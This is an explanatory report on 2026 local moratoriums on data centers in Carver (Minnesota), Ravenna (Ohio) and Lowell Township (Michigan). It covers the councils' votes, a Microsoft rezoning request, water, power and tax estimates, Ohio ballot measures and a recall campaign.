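The main objection to the pause is that a data center may never come to Carver. Johnson compared the pause with one that Carver placed on cannabis businesses in 2023, but the city had much more reason to expect applicants then because Minnesota legalized recreational cannabis that year. Three weeks after Carver's vote, Martucci (2026), in *Minnesota’s long-predicted data center boom is on shaky ground*, reported that the Nobles County Board, in the southwest of the state, had rejected a zoning change for a large computing facility. Communities elsewhere were also resisting proposals. Their resistance could slow the boom, but it could also send developers to cities with weaker rules, which is a reason for Carver to prepare.

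A study also takes staff time, and a consultant costs money. Carver's planners have to do this work alongside the applications they actually receive. The study is easier to justify if it produces a few paragraphs of zoning text that the city can keep for years than if staff spend the year reading news about other places.

A pause can also discourage investors. Elizabeth Shaffer, a Minneapolis council member who voted against her city's pause in May, said it sent the message that Minneapolis was "closed for business," according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council imposes six-month halt on data centers* (2026). Her objection applies less to Carver, which had no data center investor to lose and no site for a large campus. But Miklian thinks developers notice such signals and see an early restriction as evidence that a community will be harder to build in. Residents who want no data centers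 would welcome that effect, but Smith told the council she wanted to balance economic development with the other concerns.

The most persuasive objection is only to the pause, since a city can write data center rules while its ordinary zoning stays in force. When the council of Minnetrista, a suburb west of Minneapolis, debated a pause in August 2026, one member supported the study but opposed the pause. At least two Minnesota cities have apparently tried writing rules without one. Harmony, a small city in the southeast of the state, held open planning sessions with its council, economic development authority and planning board "rather than reacting to a specific proposal," according to the City of Harmony's *Harmony Data Center Ordinance Planning Process Overview* (2026). Grant, a city northeast of St. Paul, included data centers in a general cleanup of its zoning code, which Haskamp described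 to the council in August (*Consideration of proposed ordinance changes to Chapter 30 and Chapter 32*, 2026).

This approach avoids a public halt, but it leaves the city exposed if a developer files an application before the rules are ready. In Carver that risk was small in April, since the large sites lay outside the city. The pause also did little harm, because it delayed no known project. On balance the council's choice was reasonable, mainly as protection against a smaller data center on an existing industrial or commercial site. The argument for the pause weakens if the study stalls, because a company that arrived in the meantime would be delayed with no benefit to the city.

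### Eight months without a published result

By early December 2026, Carver had not published any findings, recommendations or draft rules from the study. Smith had told the council that staff would follow the news and watch how other communities responded, and that she hoped to have a better picture by spring 2027. She expected an interesting "six months, year or 18 months," though the pause would last only 12 months.

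Carver was one of the first Twin Cities suburbs to adopt a one-year pause in 2026. Colvin reports in *Eagan places 1-year pause on new data center developments* that Eagan adopted its pause on February 17. Carver followed on April 6, Rosemount on April 21, Inver Grove Heights on May 11 and Elko New Market on May 14. Hastings was considering a pause by late summer.

Carver plans to learn from its neighbors, but only Eagan's pause is due to end before Carver's, about seven weeks earlier, so Carver may have few finished suburban ordinances to copy. If each city waits to see what the others do, they could all run short of time.

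Carver can use some material from other cities before another suburb finishes its rules. Rosemount has a data center under construction and planned to study its water use and noise, according to Govly's *City Council Meeting* (2026), a summary of the April 21 meeting. The findings should be more useful to Carver than general claims about the industry. Minneapolis ended its pause without new rules, but it published research on how cities across the country regulate data centers and how the buildings affect local taxes, the environment and the power grid. The research is available through City of Minneapolis' *Data centers* (2026).

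Carver's staff could take up two issues from a City of Hastings (2026) memo: data centers that serve existing businesses, and the possibility that a change in technology could leave the buildings obsolete. A small city could struggle to find another user for a large, specialized building, so Carver might want rules on reuse or demolition before it annexes a site for a data center.

Bommarito advises local governments to begin the study immediately and to start drafting replacement rules by the midpoint of the pause, which for Carver fell in early October. He warns that courts will ask what a government accomplished during the pause, and he calls a plea for more time "an admission of inaction." Carver may have done work it has not made public, but Smith planned to return to the council around the time the pause expires. If she recommends new zoning text, the Planning Commission and the council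 will need to complete their work on it before the pause ends. Otherwise, a developer could apply under the existing code, which prompted the pause because it does not address data centers.

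## Ravenna, Ohio: ten days from a crowded committee to an emergency ordinance

Ravenna, a small city near Akron, is the seat of Portage County, Ohio. On April 20, 2026, its council adopted a one-year pause on new data centers, ten days after a committee held its first meeting on the subject. Unlike in Carver, where nobody had proposed a data center, a landowner in Ravenna had already met city staff about a particular building, though he had not applied for anything. The council hurried because the city's planning commission was due to meet on April 27 and might have accepted data centers as a conditional use.

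### The old GE plant on Route 14

The landowner, Ray Harner, owns a former General Electric plant on State Route 14, across from UH Portage Medical Center. Part of the plant already houses a Bitcoin mine, where Rubber City Data runs more than 500 servers that earn cryptocurrency by processing transactions. DiAlesandro reported in *Ravenna City Council rushes to block potential data center proposal* that Harner apparently planned to use the property as a data center, though he declined to comment.

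City Engineer Bob Finney and other administrators met Harner on April 6. Carmen Laudato, who chairs the council's planning committee, said she learned of the idea a day later, when she overheard a conversation at City Hall. She was "alarmed" that council members knew nothing about it. Dennis West, the city's economic development director, replied that nobody had told the council because nobody had brought him a formal proposal.

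Ravenna's zoning code did not mention data centers, so Laudato thought the planning commission would have no reason to turn down an application outright. Harner had said he intended to seek a conditional use permit, but had not said when. He could apply if the commission first decided that data centers were an allowable conditional use, but would have to wait if the council adopted a pause before then.

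It is far from certain that the commission would have done this on April 27. But the council had little to lose by acting a month early, and if it acted even a day late, Harner could gain a vested right, a legal claim to have his application judged under the rules in force when he filed it.

### The meeting of April 10

Laudato's committee has three members and only makes recommendations to the council. It called a special meeting for 3 p.m. on Friday, April 10, with little notice. The meeting was standing room only, according to Weekly Villager's *Ravenna Planning Commission Hosts Meeting on Data Centers*, whose headline incorrectly names the Planning Commission as the host.

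The Record-Courier reported a crowd of nearly 100 people, according to Ground News' *Not in my backyard*. Ravenna City Council's *Planning Committee Meeting Minutes* (2026) list just over 80 people, about 70 of whom were not council members or staff. The list omits at least one speaker, Frank Hairston, so the newspaper's figure is plausible. Not everyone was a Ravenna resident. Speakers came from Aurora, Shalersville and Mantua Township, and the list also includes Harner and Dennis West.

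Council President Rob Kairis told the meeting that the city was studying data centers as a citywide land-use issue and was not responding to a specific proposal. Laudato said the issue had become urgent because nearby Tallmadge was considering a pause and there had been meetings about possible projects in Shalersville and Windham. In an interview, she said the city needed to "put a hard stop on anything of this nature" until it had protections in place. Kairis's account would be easier to defend in court, but the timetable is hard to explain without Harner.

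Most of the discussion was about water. Committee member Amy Michael said Ravenna ran a Class 3 water system and that a data center could force an upgrade to Class 4, with higher staffing costs. According to the Weekly Villager, a Class 3 plant treats less than 5 million gallons a day and can operate with reduced staff. Laudato, who had recently toured the plant, said it relies on periods of low flow to let contaminants settle, and that constant heavy demand could interfere with this.

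Finney took up the water question at the committee's regular meeting on April 13. According to Ravenna City Council's minutes, he said the city would not guarantee a dedicated supply of cooling water and that applicants would need another cooling method or a backup system. He had told Harner the same thing, because the city has shutdowns and water main breaks.

Council member Tyler Marovich said older server racks use 5 to 10 kilowatts of electricity each, while racks in newer AI data centers can need up to 70. Leo Diamantis of Aurora blamed data centers for the sharp rise in prices at capacity auctions, in which the regional grid operator pays power plants to be available when needed. Miriam Frydrak, a Ravenna resident, asked what local people would get in return for higher bills.

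Donald Rankin, an organist, explained how low-frequency sound travels long distances and said it could reach the hospital and the schools. He also linked it to illness, which is a harder claim to support. Finney took the noise concern seriously but had no measurements, and he told DiAlesandro he would like to stand outside a small data center and listen.

Michael said data centers bring few permanent jobs, and Weekly Villager reports that she estimated it takes two or three people to run one. Denise Brostowitz, a resident who had researched other projects, said construction jobs are temporary and often go to outside contractors. Few jobs would also mean little income tax for Ravenna, which needed money for new police and fire buildings. In May, voters rejected an income tax increase for those buildings.

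The most widely shared speech came from Will Hollingsworth, a Reed Memorial Library employee and former programmer. Hollingsworth described working at a mattress company and training an AI program that eventually took over the job. Hollingsworth also questioned whether closed-loop cooling avoids environmental harm, urged officials to be skeptical of industry-funded studies, and said that a drop of clean water for a Ravenna child was worth more than "a billion AI-generated images."

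A video of the speech drew more than 600,000 views on Hollingsworth's TikTok channel, and one repost on X drew another 360,000, according to Nickoloff (2026), in *Inside One Ravenna Resident’s Fight Against Data Centers*. Hollingsworth called the attention "a stroke of luck" and later spoke to Twinsburg's council before it voted on its own pause. The video probably did little to change the outcome in Ravenna, because the committee's members had already spoken in favor of a pause or exploring one.

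One resident asked why the city could not simply prohibit data centers. Laudato answered that the council could pass a law faster than residents could through a petition. Three days later, she said she preferred a pause because it is more legally defensible than a ban. The committee voted unanimously on April 10 to send the proposal to the Committee of the Whole, a working session of the entire council.

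### How big was Harner's data center?

Dennis West thought the council was worrying about the wrong kind of data center. He said Ravenna would get small ones that store backups for local companies that don't want to pay for their own large server room, not "the big ones." The city administration had no objection to Harner or anyone else fitting out a building for that purpose.

West also said the Bitcoin mine had never caused a noise problem and that he did not expect a second facility to cause one. He suggested that a project like Harner's would bring a few jobs with six-figure salaries. But he acknowledged, "We don't know water usage; we don't know anything."

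The only published figures for the project's electricity are almost certainly wrong. DiAlesandro reported that Finney wanted a written commitment from the utility, FirstEnergy, to supply 22 kilowatts on top of the 10 kilowatts that Harner's own substation could "generate." Substations convert electricity from the grid; they don't generate it. Ten kilowatts shared among the Bitcoin mine's 500 servers would give each one 20 watts, and the full 32 kilowatts would be less than half of what one of the AI racks Marovich described needs.

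The intended unit was probably megawatts. At full load for a year, the two readings compare as follows:

32 kW × 8,760 hours = 280 megawatt-hours, or the annual use of about 27 average US homes

32 MW × 8,760 hours = 280,320 megawatt-hours, or the annual use of about 27,000 homes

A 32 MW data center would be larger than the IEA's range for a conventional one, but much smaller than a hyperscale site. At that size, West's description of a small backup service would be hard to accept. The description is more plausible if Harner meant to use only his existing substation.

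The water concerns are harder to judge because they depend on the cooling system. Laudato told DiAlesandro that even a small data center would require an upgrade to the treatment plant and possibly another water tower. Champaign County's draft would limit 32 MW of computing equipment to about 40,000 gallons a day, less than 1% of the 5 million gallons at the top of Class 3. Evaporative cooling could use many times more. Harner's team told Finney they had a different cooling method in mind, but Finney could not say what it was.

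West's argument supports a size threshold like Champaign County's better than it supports having no pause. A threshold of a few megawatts would have let a backup service for local businesses go ahead while the city studied larger projects. But Laudato said residents did not care what kind of data center it was and, in DiAlesandro's summary of her view, "just don't want one."

### April 20: three votes in one evening

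Ravenna City Council's *Committee of the Whole Meeting Minutes* (2026) list the data center pause as the eighth of fifteen items, between a new truck for the water plant and the appointment of the city's law director. All members present agreed to send the pause to a vote. The session ended at 6:42 p.m., and a special council meeting followed.

Ordinance 2026-067 establishes a one-year pause "on the approval of new data centers" and declares an emergency, according to Ravenna City Council's *Special Meeting Minutes* (2026). The council needed three motions to put it into effect that night.

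First, Christina West, the third member of the planning committee, moved to waive the three separate readings. Ravenna normally requires readings of an ordinance on three different days. The first formally introduces the ordinance, and the final vote comes at a later meeting. Regular council meetings are about a month apart, so without a waiver or extra meetings, the final vote could not have happened before June.

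Michael then moved to adopt the emergency clause, which lets an Ohio ordinance take effect at once. Under the state's general rules, an ordinary ordinance takes effect after 30 days, during which opponents can petition for a referendum. Even if the council had waived the readings, one would probably not have taken effect before April 27. The clause needs at least five votes in Ravenna, and a $60,000 contribution to a downtown group had received exactly five earlier that evening, passing 5-2.

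Finally, Matt Harper moved to pass the ordinance itself. All three votes on the pause were unanimous. The printed minutes give the start time as 8:40 p.m., which must be an error, because the council went into a closed session at 7:01. Before that session, it dealt with the pause and the two contributions on the agenda in about 19 minutes.

In Ravenna, the emergency clause is mostly a way to save time, so it is little evidence of how serious the council thought the threat was. Ravenna City Council's *Regular Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that on August 3 the council passed nine ordinances together, all as emergencies, including the purchase of a sewer truck and a contract for payroll software. The clause gives residents less notice and, under the general state rules, takes away their chance to force a referendum, though few people in Ravenna would have wanted one on this ordinance.

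### What Ordinance 2026-067 covers

Laudato told the council that the definitions were deliberately broad so that a company could not avoid the pause by using another name. They cover server farms, cloud computing facilities, colocation centers, cryptocurrency mines and other "high-density computing facilities." The neighboring city of Kent, whose pause Laudato had cited on April 10, used a narrower term. The title of Kent's *Ordinance No. 2026-31* (2026) refers to permits for "AI data centers," which could invite an argument over whether a backup service or a Bitcoin mine counts.

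During the pause, Ravenna cannot approve zoning permits, conditional use permits, variances, site plans or building permits for a new data center. This rules out the route Harner had mentioned and several others. The ordinance directs the planning commission to study data centers' effects on utilities and how the zoning code should classify them. The council can extend the pause if it needs more time, or end it early once new rules are in place.

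Laudato said on April 20 that she was disappointed to learn the existing Bitcoin mine had opened without council review, and she was concerned by reports that it already needed more electrical service. Michael explained that the council had no authority over the mine because it was small enough not to need planning commission approval and did not use city utility infrastructure. The pause applies to new projects, so the mine can keep running, but a large expansion could lead to a dispute over what counts as new. Laudato had told DiAlesandro that Bitcoin mines and data centers are "entirely different enterprises," though the ordinance she sponsored treats them alike.

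The pause applies only within the city, but Ravenna Township, a separate local government next door, had adopted its own on April 14. The trustees voted unanimously and agreed to consider adding a section on data centers to the township's zoning code (Ravenna Township Board of Trustees, 2026). Michael had named township land as another possible site. Shalersville had extended its pause by six months a few days before Ravenna's committee met, according to *Data center ban* (Maczko, 2026).

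### A slow start on the permanent rules

The planning committee returned to the subject on June 8, seven weeks after the vote. Laudato listed issues for future rules, including definitions, utility demand, emergency response and land use. She recommended sending the matter to the planning commission, which the ordinance had already required to study it. According to Ravenna City Council's minutes, the committee agreed only to continue the discussion and consider a referral.

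Most of the disagreement that day was about whom to invite. Kairis suggested a presentation on the benefits of data centers by Team NEO, an economic development group for northeastern Ohio, or a similar organization. He thought it would help the city write rules that could survive a lawsuit. Laudato, Michael and Moskun worried that residents would take the presentation as support for data centers. Marovich said that traditional data centers can provide legitimate services, while large AI facilities raise different concerns about energy and land. That distinction is not in the ordinance.

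Kairis had the better argument. If a developer challenges the new rules, the city will need to show that it considered evidence from both sides, and most of the speakers it had heard by June were opponents. Cynthia Miller, a resident who often attends committee meetings, made the same point during public comment.

On July 13 the committee supported an $8,000 agreement with the law firm Bricker Graydon to check that the zoning language was legally defensible and run a workshop on municipal law. Michael asked whether Ravenna could share the cost with the township, but according to Ravenna City Council's minutes, the firm could not represent both on the same matter. The full council approved the agreement on August 3, capped at $8,000. By comparison, Champaign County's draft would charge a developer $60,000 for a single noise study.

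The committee's August 10 meeting covered ward boundaries, apartment sizes and design review, with no item on data centers. At that meeting Cheryl Wood, a resident, urged the council to rewrite the whole zoning code instead of making isolated changes, according to Ravenna City Council's minutes. A full rewrite would be more coherent, but it would be hard to finish before the pause expires in April 2027. Ravenna apparently had no public draft of its data center rules by early December. Harner's plan had not resurfaced in public either, and the city could not approve it during the pause.

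Ravenna's experience with self-storage buildings suggests what may come next. The zoning code did not mention those either, and the council adopted two successive pauses while it worked on rules. In April, Christina West said members seemed more interested in limiting or banning new storage facilities than in another extension. On August 3, with the second pause about to expire, the council instead adopted business regulations and made self-storage a conditional use in the industrial district. It used the emergency clause again to avoid a gap between the pause and the new rules.

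Data centers could follow the same path, with an extension in 2027 and then a conditional use with written standards. That result might disappoint residents who came on April 10 hoping for a ban, but it would address Laudato's original complaint that the city had no standards to apply.

### The petition to stop data centers above 25 MW

At the April 10 meeting, Sam Schultz, a volunteer with Conserve Ohio, was collecting signatures for a much broader measure, a state constitutional amendment to prohibit new data centers with a peak load above 25 MW. Henry writes in *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers* that the amendment would stop most modern data centers. It would also stop Harner's if the 32 MW reading is right. Hollingsworth supported the limit as a compromise because it would still allow smaller data centers.

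Rural residents of Brown and Adams counties in southwestern Ohio started the campaign as volunteers. In early April, the Ohio Ballot Board voted unanimously to keep the proposal as a single amendment. Splitting it would have at least doubled the signatures required. The organizers still needed more than 413,000 valid signatures from half of Ohio's 88 counties by July 1, according to WYSU's *A proposed big data center ban in Ohio clears hurdle* (2026).

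Tribune Chronicle's *Data center ban fails to make fall ballot* (2026) reports that Conserve Ohio had 76,626 signatures in June, less than a fifth of the number required. The group submitted none and said it would aim for the fall 2027 ballot. It called the July deadline its "best case scenario," which is fair, since three months is very little time for volunteers to gather that many names.

The next attempt will be harder in one respect, because Ohio sets the number of signatures at 10% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, which was held in November 2026. Kasler (2026), in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*, reported that record turnout had created a challenge for the group. But if the deadline again falls around July 1, the campaign still has about seven months to collect signatures, compared with three in 2026. Local votes in November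 suggest it will find willing signers.

### Local votes in November 2026

On November 3, voters in 18 Ohio communities, not including Ravenna, decided 21 measures on data centers, more than in any other state. Thirteen of the measures would ban or heavily restrict large data centers, and many used the same 25 MW threshold as the petition. *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported an early count of at least 14 communities that had approved bans or other restrictions. A week later, *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (Costello and Nissley, 2026) described an overwhelming vote for restrictions across the state.

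| Community | What voters decided | Early result |
|---|---|---|
| Trenton | Ban on large data centers | Passed, 80% to 20% |
| Sunbury | Charter ban on data centers of 25 MW or more | Apparently passed |
| Pataskala | Charter ban on large data centers | Passed |
| Wilmington | Four rezonings for a data center project | About 80% rejected them |
| Perry | Conditions on local tax breaks for developers | Passed with more than 87% |
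| Ashville | Block on a campus already under construction | Passed |

These measures differ a lot in strength. Perry's allows a data center that meets noise limits and gives the village financial guarantees. Ashville's goes furthest and seems the most likely to end in a lawsuit, because a company has already started building. Trenton's organizers hope to keep out an 18-building Amazon campus. But timing limits a charter ban much as it limits a pause, so theirs probably won't affect a four-building Amazon campus under construction nearby.

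Five Trenton residents submitted a petition for a data center ban in July, and the Ohio Supreme Court unanimously ordered the city to let voters decide, according to WYSU's *Data center ban in southwest Ohio city must go before voters* (2026). The city had to call a special election 60 to 120 days after certifying the signatures, as Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* (2026) reports, but it did not have to use the November ballot. The order settled whether residents could vote on a ban, not whether the ban would survive a developer's challenge.

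The vote was similar elsewhere. *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) cites a count by the magazine Mother Jones of nearly 40 measures in ten states, of which the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Several of the Illinois measures were only advisory, including one in Bloomington where 77.5% favored a pause on hyperscale data centers, so the magazine exaggerates when it says that voters everywhere but Harwood banned data centers or halted planned ones.

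The November results offer Ravenna residents another option if they dislike the rules the council eventually writes. They could petition, as Trenton's residents did, for a charter amendment setting a size limit that the council could not relax by an ordinary vote. That would be a blunt measure for a city that has not yet decided whether it objects to a small backup center in an old factory.

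## Lowell Township, Michigan: a pause introduced in April and rejected in May

Lowell Township, east of Grand Rapids, was the only one of the six governments to reject a pause. Its board voted 5-2 against a six-month pause on data centers on May 18, 2026, four weeks after the first reading. The township already had a rezoning application on file, and Microsoft had publicly identified itself as the company behind it, whereas in Ravenna the landowner had only talked to city staff.

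### A business park without a sewer

The site is Covenant Business Park, 237 acres beside Interstate 96, about 190 of them buildable. The land had sat bare for more than 30 years, according to FOX 17's *200+ acres in Kent Co. receives millions from state for development*. In 2021 the township approved a planned unit development there, a form of zoning based on an overall plan for one site. Lowell's First Look's *Industrial Park Near I-96 One Step Closer to Reality* describes a preliminary plan for ten industrial buildings, four shops or restaurants and two hotels.

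The park had no sewer connection. In January 2024 the state's business development agency, the Michigan Economic Development Corporation (MEDC), awarded the park $17.5 million through the Strategic Site Readiness Program, which prepares large sites for employers. The regional development group that applied for the money put the full cost at $35 million, mostly for extending and connecting the sewer (The Right Place's *State awards $17.5 million grant to prepare Lowell Township’s Covenant Business Park* (2024)). Township Supervisor Jerry Hale, a former dairy farmer, told FOX 17 that he enjoyed looking at farmland but this land had a "much higher and better use."

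Supporters expected the park to create 3,000 jobs at an average of $24 an hour, or about $150 million a year in pay. They seem to have had factories in mind. The Michigan Economic Development Corporation's *$87.5 Million in Grants Strengthen and Accelerate Site Readiness Efforts* (2024) quotes Governor Gretchen Whitmer saying the grants would help the state "win more manufacturing projects." A data center would probably bring far fewer jobs. Bommarito gives 50 to 150 permanent workers for a hyperscale building, so the five buildings Microsoft later proposed would employ 250 to 750 people.

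### What Microsoft wanted to build

Franklin Partners, the developer that owns the park, applied in 2025 to rezone it for a data center but did not name the company involved. More people came to the planning commission's hearing that December than the township hall's limit of 121, so the chair adjourned it. Later that month the township put the application on hold at the developer's request.

Microsoft identified itself in a January 2026 letter that the township posted online. It said it had asked the seller for the delay to spend more time with the community, according to FOX 17's *Microsoft behind proposed Lowell Township data center project, company confirms*. By then many residents distrusted the process. At a board meeting that month, one of them, Jim Turner, said the real problem was a "lack of transparency."

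In June, Microsoft presented its full proposal for five data center buildings, a substation and an office building, to be built over about ten years. The City of Lowell, a separate government that would serve the park, had estimated the investment at $500 million to $1 billion. Michigan Public's *Why one Michigan township just rejected data centers* (2026) gives $1 billion.

Microsoft's display boards for a public meeting on March 5 gave no figure for the campus's power demand. Opponents put it at more than 100 MW in an online petition, *No Lowell Data Center*, which would make the campus a hyperscale site by the IEA's measure. Their figure is plausible for a $1 billion campus. A data center campus under construction in Saline Township, near Ann Arbor, is to cost $16 billion for 1,400 MW. At that rate, $1 billion would buy about 88 MW.

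The boards were more specific about water. Microsoft (2026) expected to use air-cooled chillers and circulate liquid to the chips in a closed loop, so routine water use would be mainly for drinking, handwashing and restrooms. This fits an estimate from the news outlet MLive that the data center would use about as much water as 30 homes, or 9,000 gallons a day at a typical 300 gallons per home.

The city and township proposed a development agreement that would limit the data center to one-sixth of the city water plant's expanded capacity of 3 million gallons a day, according to FOX 17's *Public hearing on potential data center in Lowell postponed*. One-sixth is 500,000 gallons a day, more than 50 times the estimate. If Microsoft is confident in its cooling design, it could accept a far lower limit.

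The township also stood to gain tax revenue. The city would levy 15.7 mills on the data center, keeping 9.7 and passing 6 to the township. A mill is $1 of tax for each $1,000 of taxable value, and Michigan generally taxes new property on half its market value. If the whole $1 billion were taxable, the township's share would be:

$1 billion ÷ 2 × 6 ÷ 1,000 = $3 million a year

The city would receive about $4.9 million. Both amounts would shrink as the servers lost value, unless Microsoft kept replacing them.

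### The approvals Microsoft needed

Microsoft owned no land in the park and called rezoning the "first of many approvals." WOOD Radio's *Lowell Township planners to consider Microsoft rezoning request* (2026) reports that the company asked the township for two changes. The first was a conditional rezoning of several parcels, in which the applicant makes promises that become binding if the township agrees. The second was an amendment to the zoning ordinance that would make data centers a permitted use in the Light Industrial district.

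In its revised request, Microsoft promised to forgo property tax abatements, pay its "fair share" for electricity and infrastructure, and use water-efficient designs. The township could easily check the first promise, but the other two would be hard to enforce unless the final agreement put numbers on them.

The text amendment deserved at least as much attention as the rezoning. Opponents argued in their petition that a 100 MW data center did not meet the township's definition of light industry, which requires operations to be enclosed and meet performance standards. The amendment would end that argument by explicitly listing data centers. It could also open other Light Industrial land to data centers whose developers had made none of Microsoft's promises.

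These requests gave the board more control than officials had in Ravenna or Carver, where the zoning codes did not mention data centers and might have allowed one. Microsoft could not build in Lowell Township until the board changed the law to allow it, so a pause was less urgent there, although the project was much further along.

### The first reading on April 20

Residents United for a Healthy Lowell, the main opposition group, had pushed for a pause since January. Its petition, *Big tech wants our community Lowell MI says no*, called for a twelve-month pause and a refusal of the rezoning "now and in the future." The proposal that reached the board was for six months.

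The board gave the moratorium a first reading on April 20 before a packed audience at Lowell High School. Betsy Lopez Wagner, a co-founder of the group, said a pause would let officials research and design zoning to protect residents and ecosystems, according to WGVU News' *Lowell Township weighs six-month moratorium on Microsoft data center development*. Residents' concerns included noise, light, water pollution and higher electricity rates. Hale put the second reading on the agenda for May 18, and the board took no action that night.

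News accounts differ on what the pause would have stopped. FOX 17's *Neighbors push for moratorium on data centers in Lowell Township* describes residents asking for a halt to new or expanded data centers. Hoodline called the proposal a freeze on new permits, while WOOD Radio called it a moratorium on "data center discussions," which is probably loose wording.

A six-month freeze on building permits alone would have had almost no effect on Microsoft, because the company still had to win the rezoning and buy the land. A freeze that also covered zoning applications would have stopped the planning commission from taking up Microsoft's request until about November 18.

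### Two votes on May 18

About 120 people came to the May meeting, and most speakers supported the pause. Resident Jessica Mazarka offered to help set up a committee of experts and urged board members to make a name for the township by defeating the project, according to Michigan Public.

Township Clerk Monica Burtt voted for the pause. She said it would give the board and the planning commission time to write a zoning ordinance that took account of six months of public comments and concerns, according to WGVU News' *Tensions boil as West Michigan township rejects pause on Microsoft data center*. Rhonda Benedict cast the other yes vote, according to Hoodline's *Lowell Data Center Showdown* (2026), which cites MLive. Hale, Carlton Blough, Andy Vander Ziel, Mark Anderson and William Thompson voted against the pause.

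Vander Ziel gave the clearest public explanation for a no vote. He told Michigan Public that he was not a subject matter expert and that the township needed to "phone a friend" before deciding its next steps, including whether to adopt a pause. The board voted to create a working group, which Blough had proposed, to draft a data center ordinance. The group would have two board members, two planning commissioners and at least three private citizens.

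Both sides therefore wanted new rules and outside help but disagreed about whether Microsoft's application should wait. The majority's position was legally reasonable, since the board could leave the rezoning undecided while the working group wrote its draft. However, Vander Ziel's argument that the board needed to learn more is also a good argument for a pause. Under Burtt's approach, the planning commission would not have had to review a large project while another group was rewriting the rules for it.

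The pause would probably not have driven Microsoft away. Dorr Township, southwest of Lowell, had adopted a pause after Microsoft bought land there, and the company said it "stands in full support of this measure." Microsoft had less reason to stay in Lowell Township, where it had bought no land, but it had already requested a delay there itself.

The board's other contested vote was on a sub-grant agreement, the contract for the township's part in the state grant. The agreement would fund water and sewer upgrades at the park, and most of the speakers had urged the board to reject it. It passed 4-3, according to Hoodline. Only two members had supported the pause, so at least one of the three who opposed the agreement had also voted against the pause.

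### Would a pause have put the grant at risk?

The grant did not depend on a data center. The state awarded it almost two years before Microsoft identified itself. The money came from $100 million that lawmakers had reserved for sites "where an end-user is unknown." The published terms describe infrastructure for industrial and commercial use. A factory or warehouse could have used the same sewer, and a pause on data centers would not have blocked applications for either.

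The more important condition was that half of the project's cost would come from other sources, including the property owner, according to the Michigan Economic Development Corporation. That $17.5 million still had to be found. Franklin Partners might have been slower to pay its share if its likely buyer had to wait, but six months is a short delay for land that had been empty for 30 years.

Some residents worried about the opposite risk, that the township would commit itself to a project that later failed. Skeptics of the Lowell grant cited Michigan's attempt to recover about $23.7 million from the developer of a stalled battery plant. The comparison is weak, because another employer could still use a sewer line if Microsoft left.

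Residents had a stronger objection to the subsidy itself. According to Microsoft's boards, the company pays for the water pipes and pumps its data centers need. If it would pay for the park's utilities, the public money might be unnecessary. The township board could have asked Microsoft for a firm offer before approving the agreement. But the grant would let the township prepare the site for someone else if Microsoft's application failed.

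### Meridian Township and the survey of local governments

The next day, May 19, Meridian Township, east of Lansing, unanimously adopted a six-month pause on data centers and battery storage. It had no data center proposals, so, like Carver, it could pause without delaying a known company or giving up expected tax revenue. Supervisor Scott Hendrickson told Michigan Public that he did not think his township was the best place for a data center but wanted rules ready "in the off chance that someone does."

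Lowell Township's board had to weigh a possible $3 million a year, a state grant and the wishes of a large company against the residents in front of it. This probably explains much of the difference between its vote and Ravenna's unanimous one. Ravenna also had a possible project, Harner's data center, but its council had little reason to want it, while Lowell Township's supervisor had spent years trying to fill the business park.

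Meridian's choice to pause data centers was the more common one in Michigan that spring. WKAR's *Meridian Township is officially putting a pause on any data centers* reports that about 50 communities had pauses. They included several of Lowell Township's neighbors in western Michigan, such as Cascade, Caledonia and Solon. In June, as Solon's pause neared its end, its planning commission released the fifth draft of its data center rules.

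A spring 2026 survey by the University of Michigan's Center for Local, State, and Urban Policy (CLOSUP) gives a much higher figure. CLOSUP's *Does jurisdiction have a moratorium* reports that 39% of responding jurisdictions had a moratorium on large-scale data centers and another 33% were considering one. Respondents answered for their own county, township, city or village, so the survey does not measure public opinion.

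| Response | Townships | Cities | All jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a moratorium | 41% | 40% | 39% |
| Considering one | 35% | 14% | 33% |
| Not considering one | 21% | 43% | 24% |
| Don't know | 4% | 3% | 4% |

The 39% cannot apply to all local governments in Michigan. The state has about 1,850 counties, townships, cities and villages, so 39% would be roughly 720, while WKAR counted about 50. Journalists' counts miss some pauses, but not hundreds. CLOSUP may have asked the question only in places where data centers had already come up, or officials in those places may have been more likely to answer. The results table doesn't include the number of respondents or the rule for who received the question.

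In the survey, 19% of jurisdictions with fewer than 1,500 people had a pause, compared with 47% of those with 5,001 to 10,000, the group that includes Lowell Township. The share was 64% in southeastern Michigan and 25% in the west central part of the Lower Peninsula. Pauses may be more common where developers are more active, or larger governments may have the staff and lawyers to draft them.

### The recall campaign

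The audience booed the May 18 vote, and some people shouted for a recall. An online petition, *Recall the Lowell Township Trustees Who Voted Against the Data Center Moratorium*, called for removing all five members of the majority. It cited Green Charter Township, another Michigan community, where voters had removed board members after a dispute over a battery plant.

The formal campaign, run by a group called Lowell Township Recall, was narrower. It submitted three petitions against Hale and two each against Anderson and Thompson, accusing them of ignoring residents and putting Microsoft's interests first. FOX 17's *Effort to remove Lowell Township officials from office advances* reports that the Kent County Election Commission unanimously approved all seven on June 16. The commission decides only whether the wording is clear and factual, so its approval did not mean it agreed with the accusations.

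The group hoped to have enough signatures by July 31. Under Michigan's published rules, a recall goes on the next regular May or November ballot at least 95 days after the petition is filed, and July 31 was 95 days before the November 3 election.

The campaign apparently missed that date but succeeded later. *3 Lowell neighbors file to challenge township board incumbents in 2027 election* (Meyer, 2026) reports that three residents filed on November 10 to run against board incumbents, citing the data center and a desire for more transparency. Michigan townships normally elect their boards in presidential election years, so the 2027 election is almost certainly the recall, probably in May.

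### Microsoft's application and the draft ordinance

With no pause in place, the planning commission took up Microsoft's revised request on June 8. Hundreds of people attended the meeting, which lasted almost six and a half hours. Microsoft presented for nearly an hour, and public comment took about three hours. The commission made no decision, according to FOX 17's *No decision reached after lengthy Lowell Township meeting on Microsoft data center proposal*.

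Resident Nicole Ronda said data center companies were coming to Michigan for its water, regardless of what they promised. Ryan Bennett, a business manager for the plumbers and pipefitters union, thought Microsoft had become more open and wanted local workers to get the construction jobs. The commission scheduled more sessions with Microsoft for June and July, and one on July 27 with Consumers Energy, the electric utility.

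On November 16 the advisory committee presented its draft ordinance to the township board. *Lowell Township leaders review proposed ordinance for potential data center developments* (Meyer, 2026) describes nearly 30 pages of requirements a developer would have to meet before a project could go forward. By early December the board had apparently not adopted the draft or approved Microsoft's rezoning, and it had not held another vote on a pause.

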